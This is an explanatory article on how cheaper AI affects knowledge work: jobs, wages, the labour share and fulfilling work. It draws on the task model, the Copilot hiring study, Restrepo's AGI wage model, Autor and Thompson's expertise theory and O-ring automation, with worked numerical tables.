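# AI and the value of knowledge work: jobs, pay, ownership and fulfilling careers

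## Knowledge work, and how cheaper AI changes what it earns

Knowledge work is paid work that consists mainly of handling information and exercising judgment, such as law, software development, design, accounting, research and office administration. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft contracts, write software and analyse accounts, and they keep getting cheaper to use. Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether this will strip knowledge work of its value, and about what that value consists of. A person can lose an income, a share of the wealth that machines produce, or an occupation worth having, and a remedy for one loss may not help at all with the others.

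### What counts as knowledge work

The management writer Peter Drucker brought the term "knowledge work" into use around 1960. *Knowledge-Worker Productivity* (Drucker, 1999) contrasts it with manual work. A worker who fits wheels on a car assembly line never has to ask what to do next, because the chassis arrives on one line and the wheel on another. An engineer has to ask several times a day whether to finish the design, write the report or go to the meeting. Drucker concluded that knowledge workers must define their own task, that they need autonomy and continuous learning to do it well, and that the quality of their output matters at least as much as the quantity. He thought they might already make up two-fifths of the US workforce.

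Current counts are higher. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) put management, professional, sales and office occupations at 62.4% of US employment in 2025. They call these occupations "cognitive", and their online tool labels the people in them "knowledge workers". This group includes nurses, schoolteachers and shop cashiers, who spend much of the day on their feet or face to face with other people, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on knowledge work than to a measure of its core. The economists acknowledge that any two-way split of occupations is a simplification.

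Some of the knowledge in these jobs is codified, meaning it can be written down and taught: tax rules, the syntax of a programming language, the standard clauses of a lease. The rest is tacit, and people gain it by doing the job. A lawyer learns which clients are likely to resist a settlement, and a programmer learns which part of an old system breaks when anyone changes it. Before AI, computers could do only work that programmers had reduced to explicit rules. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, point out that AI learns from examples instead, so it can do work that calls for discretion. Many of those examples are written, though, so codified knowledge will probably become less scarce sooner than tacit knowledge.

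### The task model

Economists usually analyse this with the task model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Besides the price of compute, the computing capacity that AI systems use, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a paper by two employees of the AI company micro1, counts failed attempts and the human time spent reviewing and correcting the result. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, which costs the firm $60. If checking the AI's version takes 15 minutes, that costs $15, so the firm will switch only if the compute costs less than $45. In this model, firms give more tasks to AI when compute gets cheaper, and also when AI becomes more reliable, because it needs less checking.

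When tasks do move to AI, the immediate effect is displacement, which is the loss of tasks, jobs or hiring because a machine now does the work. This can happen without layoffs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studies GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms. (Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Early adopters were already hiring more than other firms before Copilot existed, so simply comparing the two groups would mislead. The study instead uses contract reviews that GitHub and its customers had scheduled before Copilot's launch. Firms with early reviews tended to adopt early, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

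After a year, adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% among firms that adopted AI because of these reviews. Separations did not change. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady, although firms began to choose people with longer experience and more advanced degrees. This pattern fits the guess that AI reduces demand for codified skill first. In laboratory studies, however, novices gain the most speed from AI, so making workers more productive does not necessarily increase demand for them. The study covers large firms at an early stage of adoption, and some of the juniors they did not hire may have found work at smaller firms.

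But cheaper output can raise demand for workers, because people buy more of a product when its price falls, which creates more of the work people still do. Customers may also spend what they save on other things that take labour to make. How much this helps workers depends on the size of the saving. Suppose AI takes over a task that used to cost $100 in wages. If the AI does it for $95, workers lose $100 and customers have only $5 more to spend, with the other $95 going to whoever owns the AI. If the AI does it for $10, customers have $90 more to spend. Economists call the $95 case "so-so automation", a phrase from *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019). Korinek and colleagues show that average wages can fall when the saving is small and investors are slow to supply more capital, so mediocre AI can be worse for wages than excellent AI.

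The same arithmetic applies to the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for working, with the rest going to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues set the US labour share at 60%, the conventional figure. Unless something offsets the effect, the share falls when machines take over tasks from people, even if everyone's income rises.

The main candidate is new tasks, meaning kinds of work for people that did not exist before a technology created them. Economists call their effect reinstatement. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share. Data science is a recent example. The job title dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about six in ten Americans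 at work in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that nobody used in 1940.

Those large numbers cover eight decades, and they are less reassuring for three reasons. First, new work is not always good work. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, where the skills were already plentiful and so the pay was low. Second, new work tends to come late. In a simulation by Esposito and Zhang, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6% at once, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a percent. Third, new tasks are not created at a steady rate. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed slow employment growth in the three decades before 2019 partly to faster displacement and partly to weaker creation of new tasks.

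The outcome also depends on whether AI does a task alone (automation) or helps a worker do it (augmentation). If AI reviews a contract alone, the whole fee a lawyer would have earned goes to the owners of capital, however little the firm saves. If a lawyer uses AI to review the contract faster, the lawyer keeps the fee but spends less time on the work, so augmentation can also reduce the labour a task uses. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, demand for a task rises by only half as much as its price falls, so half of the labour that augmentation saves leaves the task.

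Researchers try to predict where these effects will occur by measuring exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is doing. Exposure scores give little indication of whether demand for the work will rise or fall. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of US workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

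### A report that takes ten hours

The same AI can shrink one trade and enlarge another. Suppose a consultant's report takes ten paid hours, and AI takes over four of them at negligible cost, leaving six. If labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls by 40%.

What happens to the total number of paid hours then turns on demand elasticity, which measures how strongly the quantity bought responds to a change in price. Call it *e* and assume that it stays constant. Customers will buy 0.6^(−e) times as many reports as before. Each report takes 0.6 times as many hours. Total hours therefore become 0.6 × 0.6^(−e), or 0.6^(1−e), times the old level. For a trade that used to sell 100 reports, and so 1,000 hours of work, the results are these:

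| Demand elasticity | Reports sold | Paid hours | Hours compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 129 | 775 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 167 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 278 | 1,667 | 1.67 |

The AI is the same in every row. Checking its work makes the change in total hours smaller, whether hours rise or fall. If review uses up one of the four hours saved, the price falls by only 30%, and at an elasticity of 0.5 total hours drop to about 0.84 of the old level instead of 0.77.

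In *AI and Jobs*, Bessen (2018) derived the rule that labour-saving technology adds jobs in an industry when its demand elasticity is above 1 and removes them when it is below, and tested it on the history of American manufacturing. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the 19th century, yet employment grew because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* explains that the average adult in the early 19th century had one set of clothing and wanted more, but by the mid-20th century most people had full closets and bought little more when prices fell further. The constant elasticity in the table is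 therefore a simplification that becomes less accurate as prices drop, and a trade can move from the bottom row to the top one after decades.

Where knowledge work stands on that path is much harder to say, and it surely differs by trade. A company needs one audit a year however cheap audits become, but many people who could use a lawyer do without one because of the price. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) documents that real household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend even as more people represented themselves in court. It also found no systematic sign that demand fell faster in legal specialties where AI performs better. This is evidence that paid demand has not collapsed, but it doesn't show what clients would do if fees fell by 40%, because none of it comes from a fall that large.

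High elasticity of demand is also not enough by itself. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) adds the condition that people must be hard to replace in making the product, and illustrates it with an occupation that produces reports from software and analysts' hours. Suppose each accounts for half the cost, an AI upgrade doubles what the software does for the money, and total spending on reports stays the same. If software and analysts are easy to swap (an elasticity of substitution of 5), the analysts' share of the cost drops from 50% to about 6%, and they lose nearly nine-tenths of their hours. If they are hard to swap (an elasticity of 0.5), the analysts' share rises to about 59%, and their hours increase by about 17%. If AI does all ten hours of the report, no amount of extra demand brings any of them back. Bessen left complete automation out of his model because he considered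 it rare.

### The job, the pay and the part worth doing

The discussion so far has assumed a constant hourly wage, but in practice the wage may change. Devaluation is a fall in what a skill earns, whether or not the person keeps a job. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that expertise commands high pay only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn the guard's job in one to three days, while a controller needs years of training.

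AI can remove that scarcity without removing the job. The three economists imagine a tool that guides an untrained person through the maintenance of an airliner. Airlines might hire more mechanics as a result, but they would have no reason to keep paying for certified skill, so mechanics' pay would fall. Pay for the 1,667 hours in the table's last row could fall for the same reason if a newcomer could learn in a week how to do the six hours of work that remain in each report. The effect on pay depends largely on which tasks AI automates. Korinek and colleagues cite work by Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the inexpert parts of an occupation raises the wage for what is left, while automating the expert parts lowers it.

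A worker can also keep the job and the salary but lose the part of the work worth doing. Drucker describes a large hospital where nurses complained of "chores" such as paperwork, flower arranging and phone calls from relatives. Once a clerk on each floor took these over, the nurses' time at the bedside more than doubled, and their very high quit rate fell almost to nothing. A machine that did the chores would be welcome for the same reason, but one that did the nursing and left the paperwork would be a loss, even at full pay. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed the word processor because it saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI threatened to do the storytelling. This put at risk both their pay and what philosophers call the goods of work: mastery, contribution, community and recognition.

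These losses don't always occur together. At the firms that adopted Copilot, existing staff mostly kept their jobs while applicants lost out. The imagined aircraft mechanics keep their jobs but lose pay and craft. Someone with a large enough income from other sources could lose a job without becoming poorer.

There are roughly four views on how AI will affect knowledge work. Some people think AI will take most of the value out of expert work, because it will do nearly all the tasks and leave people with little that is scarce to sell. Others expect expert work to change but keep its value, as cheaper output increases demand and new tasks appear. A third group would accept the end of much work but objects to who will own the wealth that replaces wages. A fourth sees the loss of fulfilling work as a harm in itself that money can't make up for. These groups disagree about how much work AI will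 take over completely and how soon, whether demand and new tasks will keep pace, whether money can substitute for a career, and whether labour policy or intellectual property law could change the result.

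## The view that AI will take most of the value out of expert work

Those who expect AI to take most of the value out of expert work point to two trends. AI systems do more and more professional work to a standard that clients accept, and the cost of any given level of ability keeps falling. If both continue, customers will be able to get what accountants and designers sell from a machine for very little. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of the end of such a process, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, yet the average wage can be higher than it is today.

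### What AI can do, and what it costs

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web development. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The project counts as automated if they judge the AI's version at least as good.

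*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, reached 41.3% in November 2026, compared with about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

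In the results up to Fable 5, the models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the professionals longer. They finished some coding and digital art work in minutes when a person would have needed hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a game in real time, which a skilled person does quickly.

The main difficulty is checking AI's work. For one architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was malformed. A client would have had to open the model to notice. An AI system that the Center for AI Safety used as a judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

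There is also evidence that freelance projects overstate the models' abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the ordinary work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its own capability index. The two tests may give such different impressions because a freelance project comes with a written brief and all its files, whereas much of what an employee needs to know is tacit.

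*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The pace differs a lot from test to test. The price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, far faster than average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another. The companies with the best models can't easily keep an ability expensive, because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

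At any given time, though, the most capable model is not the cheap one. Fable 5.2 does well only at its high-effort setting, where it remains very expensive despite a price cut, according to the French trade press article *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (LeMagIT, 2026). The Center for AI Safety budgeted up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5. At that budget, a model that succeeds on 41.3% of projects would cost up to $363 for each one a client would accept, not counting the cost of checking the work. If prices for this kind of work also fell 13-fold in a year, that figure would drop to $28, and checking would be most of the remaining expense.

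Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to judge, although the Stanford figures cited earlier show nothing on that scale so far. Amodei's company sells the technology he is warning about, which may make him quicker than others to believe in its power.

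This view needs a theory of wages, because a forecast about jobs doesn't explain why people who lose one kind of work could not find another at similar pay, as many did after earlier waves of automation.

### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes one argument for this view. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The paper consists mostly of proofs, which readers can check regardless of the author's affiliations. The proofs depend on the strong premises that AI can do all economically valuable work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and that the world's stock of compute grows without limit.

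For each kind of work, the model starts from the equation

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the hours people put in, Q is the compute that AI systems spend on it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one human hour. Suppose that replacing an hour of tax advice takes 5 units of compute. Ten hours of advisers' time and 20 units of compute then produce 10 + 20/5 = 14 hours of tax advice. AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. This makes automation possible everywhere but not always worthwhile, because compute that goes into tax advice can't go into anything else.

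Restrepo includes physical work by letting Q stand for a bundle of energy and computing power that runs machines as well as software. He also includes therapy and care, assuming that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch.

The model then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand if output is to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include energy, food, science, logistics and decision-making. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo suggests that it includes arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges, and possibly that of academic economists.

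The economists Benzell and Fradkin point out in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* that the word "bottleneck" causes confusion. Most people who discuss AI use it to mean a small step that still needs a human, such as supplying a bank account number. Restrepo uses it to mean something the economy can never have enough of.

AI ends up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. Total output can grow without limit, because people could always spread the growing stock of compute across every task and get more of everything. If only people did a bottleneck task, their fixed hours would keep the amount of this work the same, and its price would keep climbing. Meanwhile, an extra unit of compute would be worth less and less in its other uses because there is so much of it. Eventually compute would be worth more in the bottleneck, and people would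 move some of it there.

From that point the cost of compute sets a ceiling on the wage. If $30 of compute can replace an hour of an accountant's time, no firm will pay $80 for the hour. The accountant can still earn $30, because an hour of their work frees that compute for other uses, so AGI does not push wages to zero. But the accountant loses the other $50, which firms used to pay because only an accountant could do the job.

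The ceiling on pay also applies to people who move into supplementary work. They may go on doing this work without competition from AI, but only as long as they charge less than the compute would cost. Restrepo argues that automating it would waste compute because so many people already do it for such low pay.

### An accountant and an electrician

The effect on particular people depends on the order in which AI learns their work. Suppose an economy has one accountant and one electrician, and output per hour equals $100 times the square root of the product of accounting work and electrical work, so both tasks are bottlenecks. One unit of compute can replace an hour of accounting, and four units can replace an hour of electrical work. These numbers are illustrative, but the wages follow from Restrepo's model.

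| Stage | Output per hour | Accountant's wage | Electrician's wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 | $50 | $50 | 100% |
| AI does accounting only, 99 units of compute | $1,000 | $5 | $500 | 50.5% |
| AI does both, 99 units | $2,600 | $25 | $100 | 4.8% |
| AI does both, 990 units | $24,875 | $25 | $100 | 0.5% |

When AI can do only the accounting, accounts become almost worthless and electrical work becomes the scarce input. When AI can do electrical work too, the electrician's pay drops from $500 to $100. The accountant's pay recovers somewhat, because there is now far more electrical work for the accounts to go with. After that, ten times the compute produces nearly ten times the output, but neither wage changes.

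Restrepo describes two ways of getting to this end point. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay for a given skill falls temporarily whenever AI takes over one of its tasks. If algorithms are the limiting factor, firms have spare compute and automate each task as soon as they can, so pay can collapse suddenly, as the electrician's does in the third row. Workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums in the meantime. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so the gradual path seems the closer description for now, though more chips or more efficient software could change that.

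The example also shows that falling AI prices alone don't make experts poorer. If the compute needed for both tasks fell 13-fold, neither wage in the last two rows would change, because each unit of compute would also produce 13 times as much. The accountant loses because AI can replace accounting more cheaply than electrical work. AI has learned largely from text and code, and if that makes office reasoning cheaper to copy than skilled manual work, the decades-long pay advantage of office expertise could reverse.

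### The labour share

Because wages stop growing while output does not, the labour share falls towards zero. Restrepo derives an upper limit for it. Let H be the compute it would take to replace everybody's work, and Q the compute that actually exists. The labour share can be no higher than

H / (Q + H)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. Multiplying the low figure by 8 billion people gives a total human capacity, H, of 8 × 10^25. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity, Q, at 10^21 operations a second. With those numbers, labour could in principle keep up to 99.999% of income. That limit would fall to 50% if Q reached 8 × 10^25 and to 0.8% if it reached 10^28.

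The formula applies only once AI does all bottleneck work, so the 99.999% does not describe the present. But it does show that inventing AGI would not be enough to move most work from people to AI. With today's computers, AGI that needed as much computing as a brain could replace only about 100,000 people (10^21 divided by 10^16), so humans would still do nearly all work.

Both inputs are very uncertain. At the high estimate for the brain, 10^18, the limit with 10^28 operations of compute is 44% instead of 0.8%. But AI might do a person's work with a thousandth of the computing a brain uses, and then 10^25 operations would be enough to lower the limit to 0.8%.

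How soon the world could get there depends on how fast compute grows. Restrepo notes that capacity rose from 10^15 to 10^18 between 1980 and 2007. At that pace, growing from 10^21 to 10^28 would take 63 years. Epoch AI estimates that AI compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year, a pace that would shorten the time to about 17 years.

The income that shifts away from labour goes to whoever owns the compute, which raises a separate dispute about ownership. Restrepo ends with a loss other than income. He writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

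### Why average wages can still rise

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their pre-AI level during the transition. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much per head as people did then. In a competitive market, firms have already arranged production so that no such move could raise total output. The group must therefore add at least as much outside the zone as it would inside, and in this model people earn what they add.

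The guarantee applies only to the average wage, so individual workers can still lose. In the table, the average wage rises from $50 to $62.50 while the accountant's is cut in half. The predictions that AI will make expertise worthless and that workers as a whole will gain could therefore both be right.

The proof also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would need land, energy and materials, and their owners could sell them to AI companies instead. If a field earned more under a data centre than under wheat, its rent would rise, and wages might buy less food than before. Benzell calls the unlimited supply of such resources a naive simplification, because powerful AI might use up what people need in order to work at all. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in this case. He replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs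 would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

That reply is more reassuring to people who own land than to people who rent it. Still, Benzell estimated a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today, and raised the estimate to 71% after going through the paper.

### Comparative advantage

A common objection to this view is that people will always have something worth selling, even in an economy full of AI. It applies an argument by the 19th-century economist David Ricardo, who showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as each concentrates on what it does relatively well.

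Restrepo agrees that people will still have work, but not that this protects their wages. Suppose AI systems specialised in some kinds of work and left the rest to people. The amount of work AI did would keep growing with compute, while the amount people did would stay the same. If some of the human work limited total output, leaving it to people alone would waste an enormous amount of potential output, so firms would use compute for that work too.

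Restrepo points out that Ricardo's two-country example requires only one country to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the price at which they trade. AI is the large country here. In the table, four units of compute can do either one hour of electrical work or four hours of accounting, so the electrician can never earn more than four times what the accountant does. The electrician should still do electrical work because that is their comparative advantage, but the cost of compute determines what it pays.

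### If AGI or unlimited compute never arrives

The conclusion changes if even one bottleneck task stays permanently beyond AI. The economy then stays in the table's second row. As compute grows, the people who do that task become more valuable without limit, and labour keeps about half of all income. A hundredfold increase in accounting output multiplies the electrician's pay by ten.

This is good for labour but not for every expert, since the accountant's pay shrinks by the same factor. How much this hurts the accountant depends on whether skills carry over from one job to another. If the accountant could retrain as an electrician, both would earn about $350 an hour. Of all the stages in the table, partial automation is the worst for people whose skill AI has copied and who can't switch jobs, and the best for anyone who can.

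If AGI arrives but compute stops growing, labour's share of income depends on where it stops. Up to about 10^24 operations a second, labour could still receive nearly 99% of income under the formula above, and people would keep much of the work because compute would have better uses. Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could reach 10^54 in the long run, so physics does not seem to impose a limit soon, though power supply, chip factories and public opposition to data centres might.

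The evidence on ability doesn't settle whether AGI will come. A model that completes 41.3% of freelance projects is far beyond what sceptics expected in 2025, but the argument depends on AI being able to do every bottleneck task. The tasks it still can't do can be unexpected ones, such as playtesting a game in real time.

### Work that only a person can do

Some services may be hard to automate because the customer is paying for a person. Benzell's example is the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son give five silver pieces to a *kohen*, a member of the priestly family. More computing power cannot make a machine a member of that family. Fradkin was not convinced and said it is easy to imagine a virtual *kohen* collecting the money.

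Restrepo answers that a big enough advantage in quality would persuade people to choose AI. He doubts that anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI equaled the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour, or that parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive for medicine, where people want to get well, but less so for a ritual or a live concert, where the person performing is part of what the audience came for. To cover these cases, the model would need an infinite α, which Restrepo's definition of AGI rules out.

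Even so, work that only humans can do would not necessarily protect labour's share of income. If people want only so many ceremonies and concerts however rich they become, they will spend a shrinking share of their income on them, and labour's share will still fall towards zero. If they keep spending a constant share, labour will receive at least that share. If it were 5% and the economy grew a hundredfold, workers would receive five times today's total output, or about eight times what all workers earn now at a labour share of 60%.

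Benzell sees a more than 90% chance that labour's share of income will fall very far, to between 5% and 20%, but a less than 10% chance that it will drop below 1% within a century of AGI. Fradkin doubts that results about an infinitely distant future are much use for predicting the next hundred years.

Even if Benzell is right, the work that survives may not depend on expertise as much as it does today. Few clients care who prepared their tax return, as long as it is correct. The professionals best placed to benefit are those, such as judges and perhaps doctors, whose decisions people want a human being to be responsible for. They would be valued more for their presence and responsibility than for their knowledge.

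## The view that expert work will change but keep its value

Restrepo's conclusion depends on AI learning to do every kind of work that growth requires. Until then, machines will do part of a job and people will do the rest, and several economists argue that the human part can become more valuable. They accept that AI will take over much of what accountants, programmers and doctors do today, but they think these people will probably still have something scarce to sell.

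### Which part of the job AI takes

The MIT researchers Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from two office jobs that computers transformed. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks kept stock records and worked out prices. Software could do much of both jobs, so the usual task model suggests that the two groups should have fared alike. In fact their fortunes went in opposite directions (pay is per hour and adjusted for inflation):

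| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the computers left for people. Accounting software automated filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with the complicated reconciliations, which fewer people can do. Inventory systems and handheld scanners automated tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

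The explanation assumes that people who can do a hard task can also do the easy ones, but not the other way round, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain in it. Automating the hard tasks therefore lets new people in, which raises employment and lowers pay, while automating the easy ones shuts people out, which lowers employment and raises pay. The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. For example, proofreading is a side task for a professor but the core skill of an editorial assistant.

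To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 US occupations from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated how expert each task was by the vocabulary in its description, assuming that a task described with a rare word from one field, such as "conduit", is probably expert work. When an occupation's tasks became one standard deviation more expert, its pay typically ended up 18% higher, and its employment about 40% lower, than they otherwise would have been.

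This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but it is a weak guide to any single occupation. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks. Accounting clerks' average pay may also have risen partly because the least skilled clerks left, which would raise the average even if nobody earned more. Autor and Thompson could not separate this effect from real raises with confidence. They also concede that the number of clerks may have fallen because companies need only so much bookkeeping.

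Expertise kept its value for the people who stayed in the occupation, but the occupation as a whole did not gain. The combined pay of all accounting clerks, calculated as jobs multiplied by hourly pay, was about $21 million per hour in 1980 and about $20 million in 2018.

Autor and Thompson's later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), applies the same reasoning to AI. AI does the easy part of a senior software engineer's job, such as boilerplate code and routine debugging, so senior pay should rise. Writing working code was the expert part of a junior engineer's job, so Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall, though more people might enter the field because it requires less technical skill. The Copilot study described earlier is consistent with the prediction for senior engineers, but not with more people entering the field, since firms hired far fewer juniors. The model assumes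 that customers buy a lot more when a product gets cheaper, but in the first year, at least, sales did not grow enough to keep juniors in demand.

Their other example is medicine. If AI diagnoses well, doctors' expertise becomes less scarce, and nurse practitioners could take on work that only doctors do now, if licensing rules let them. Rural patients and nurse practitioners would benefit. But diagnosticians would earn less, according to the same theory that predicts higher pay for senior programmers.

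Some early evidence comes from AI itself. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) summarises research by Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations where AI could do many of the tasks. Pay rose where AI could do the routine part of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where it could do the specialised part, as in junior software engineering. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) found no meaningful job loss on average in Germany between 2017 and 2023. Workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while others often lost. The German data end before AI could do whole projects, so they reflect the effects of less capable AI than today's.

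The argument fails if AI takes the expert part of most jobs, and nothing about the technology makes it start with the easy tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) looks at reinforcement learning, in which a system practises a task and receives a score for each attempt. If a computer can check the results, the system can keep improving until it is better than the best human workers. With this method, how easily success can be verified matters more than how much expertise the task takes. Working out the tax on a complicated merger takes years of training, but it may be easier for AI to learn than calming an upset client, which takes no degree, because much of the tax answer can be checked against rules.

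Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimate that workers with moderate exposure to AI gain on average and workers with high exposure lose. In their model, pay rises for social skills and falls for analytical skills, which are much of what universities teach.

Autor and Thompson accept that the benign phase may end. They note that a human and a computer together briefly played better chess than either alone, until computers improved and the human became a hindrance. They suspect that customer service may be following the same pattern. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, and less sure about 2040 and 2050.

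### When one weak step spoils the product

A second reason for optimism is that the steps of a job depend on one another. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go well. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to AI and find that a worker's income can rise when machines take over some tasks, because good work on the remaining tasks is then worth more.

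The economist Alex Imas, of the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, sets out the mechanism in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* To illustrate, suppose a consultant has eight hours for a project with four tasks: research, analysis, slides and client meetings. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the project's value is the four qualities multiplied together. Two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. AI then takes over one task after another, and the consultant divides the eight hours among the remaining tasks.

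| Tasks AI does | Consultant's hours per remaining task | Value if AI's quality is 2 | Value if AI's quality is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 | 152 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 4 | none | 16 | 4,096 |

An AI with a quality of 2 is no better at any task than the consultant was at the start, but handing it two tasks quadruples the value of the project, because the consultant can spend twice as long on each of the other two. (An AI half as good would leave the value unchanged at 16.) If the firm then dismissed the consultant, the value would drop from 64 back to 16, so the consultant is in a strong position to ask for more money. Whether the firm still needs as many consultants depends on demand elasticity, as in the example of the ten-hour report.

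An AI with a quality of 8 does a task as well as the consultant would after spending the whole day on it. As this AI takes over more tasks, the consultant's work becomes more valuable, until the AI takes over the last task and the consultant's work is worth nothing. The example overstates how much the consultant gains from extra time, since eight hours of client meetings are probably not four times as good as two, so in practice AI would need a quality of less than 8 to take over the last task.

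The change may come abruptly. Gans and Goldfarb show that firms can have reason to automate several tasks at once, even when the technology improves smoothly. Imas explains that spending $10 million to automate one task saves little if the firm still needs the worker for nineteen others, but saves the whole salary if that task is the last. Imas therefore concludes that truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, are in more danger than management consultants, who have seven or eight. A reader commenting on the essay warned that the consultants' value could rise for years and then disappear suddenly, once other firms have automated all but one of their tasks.

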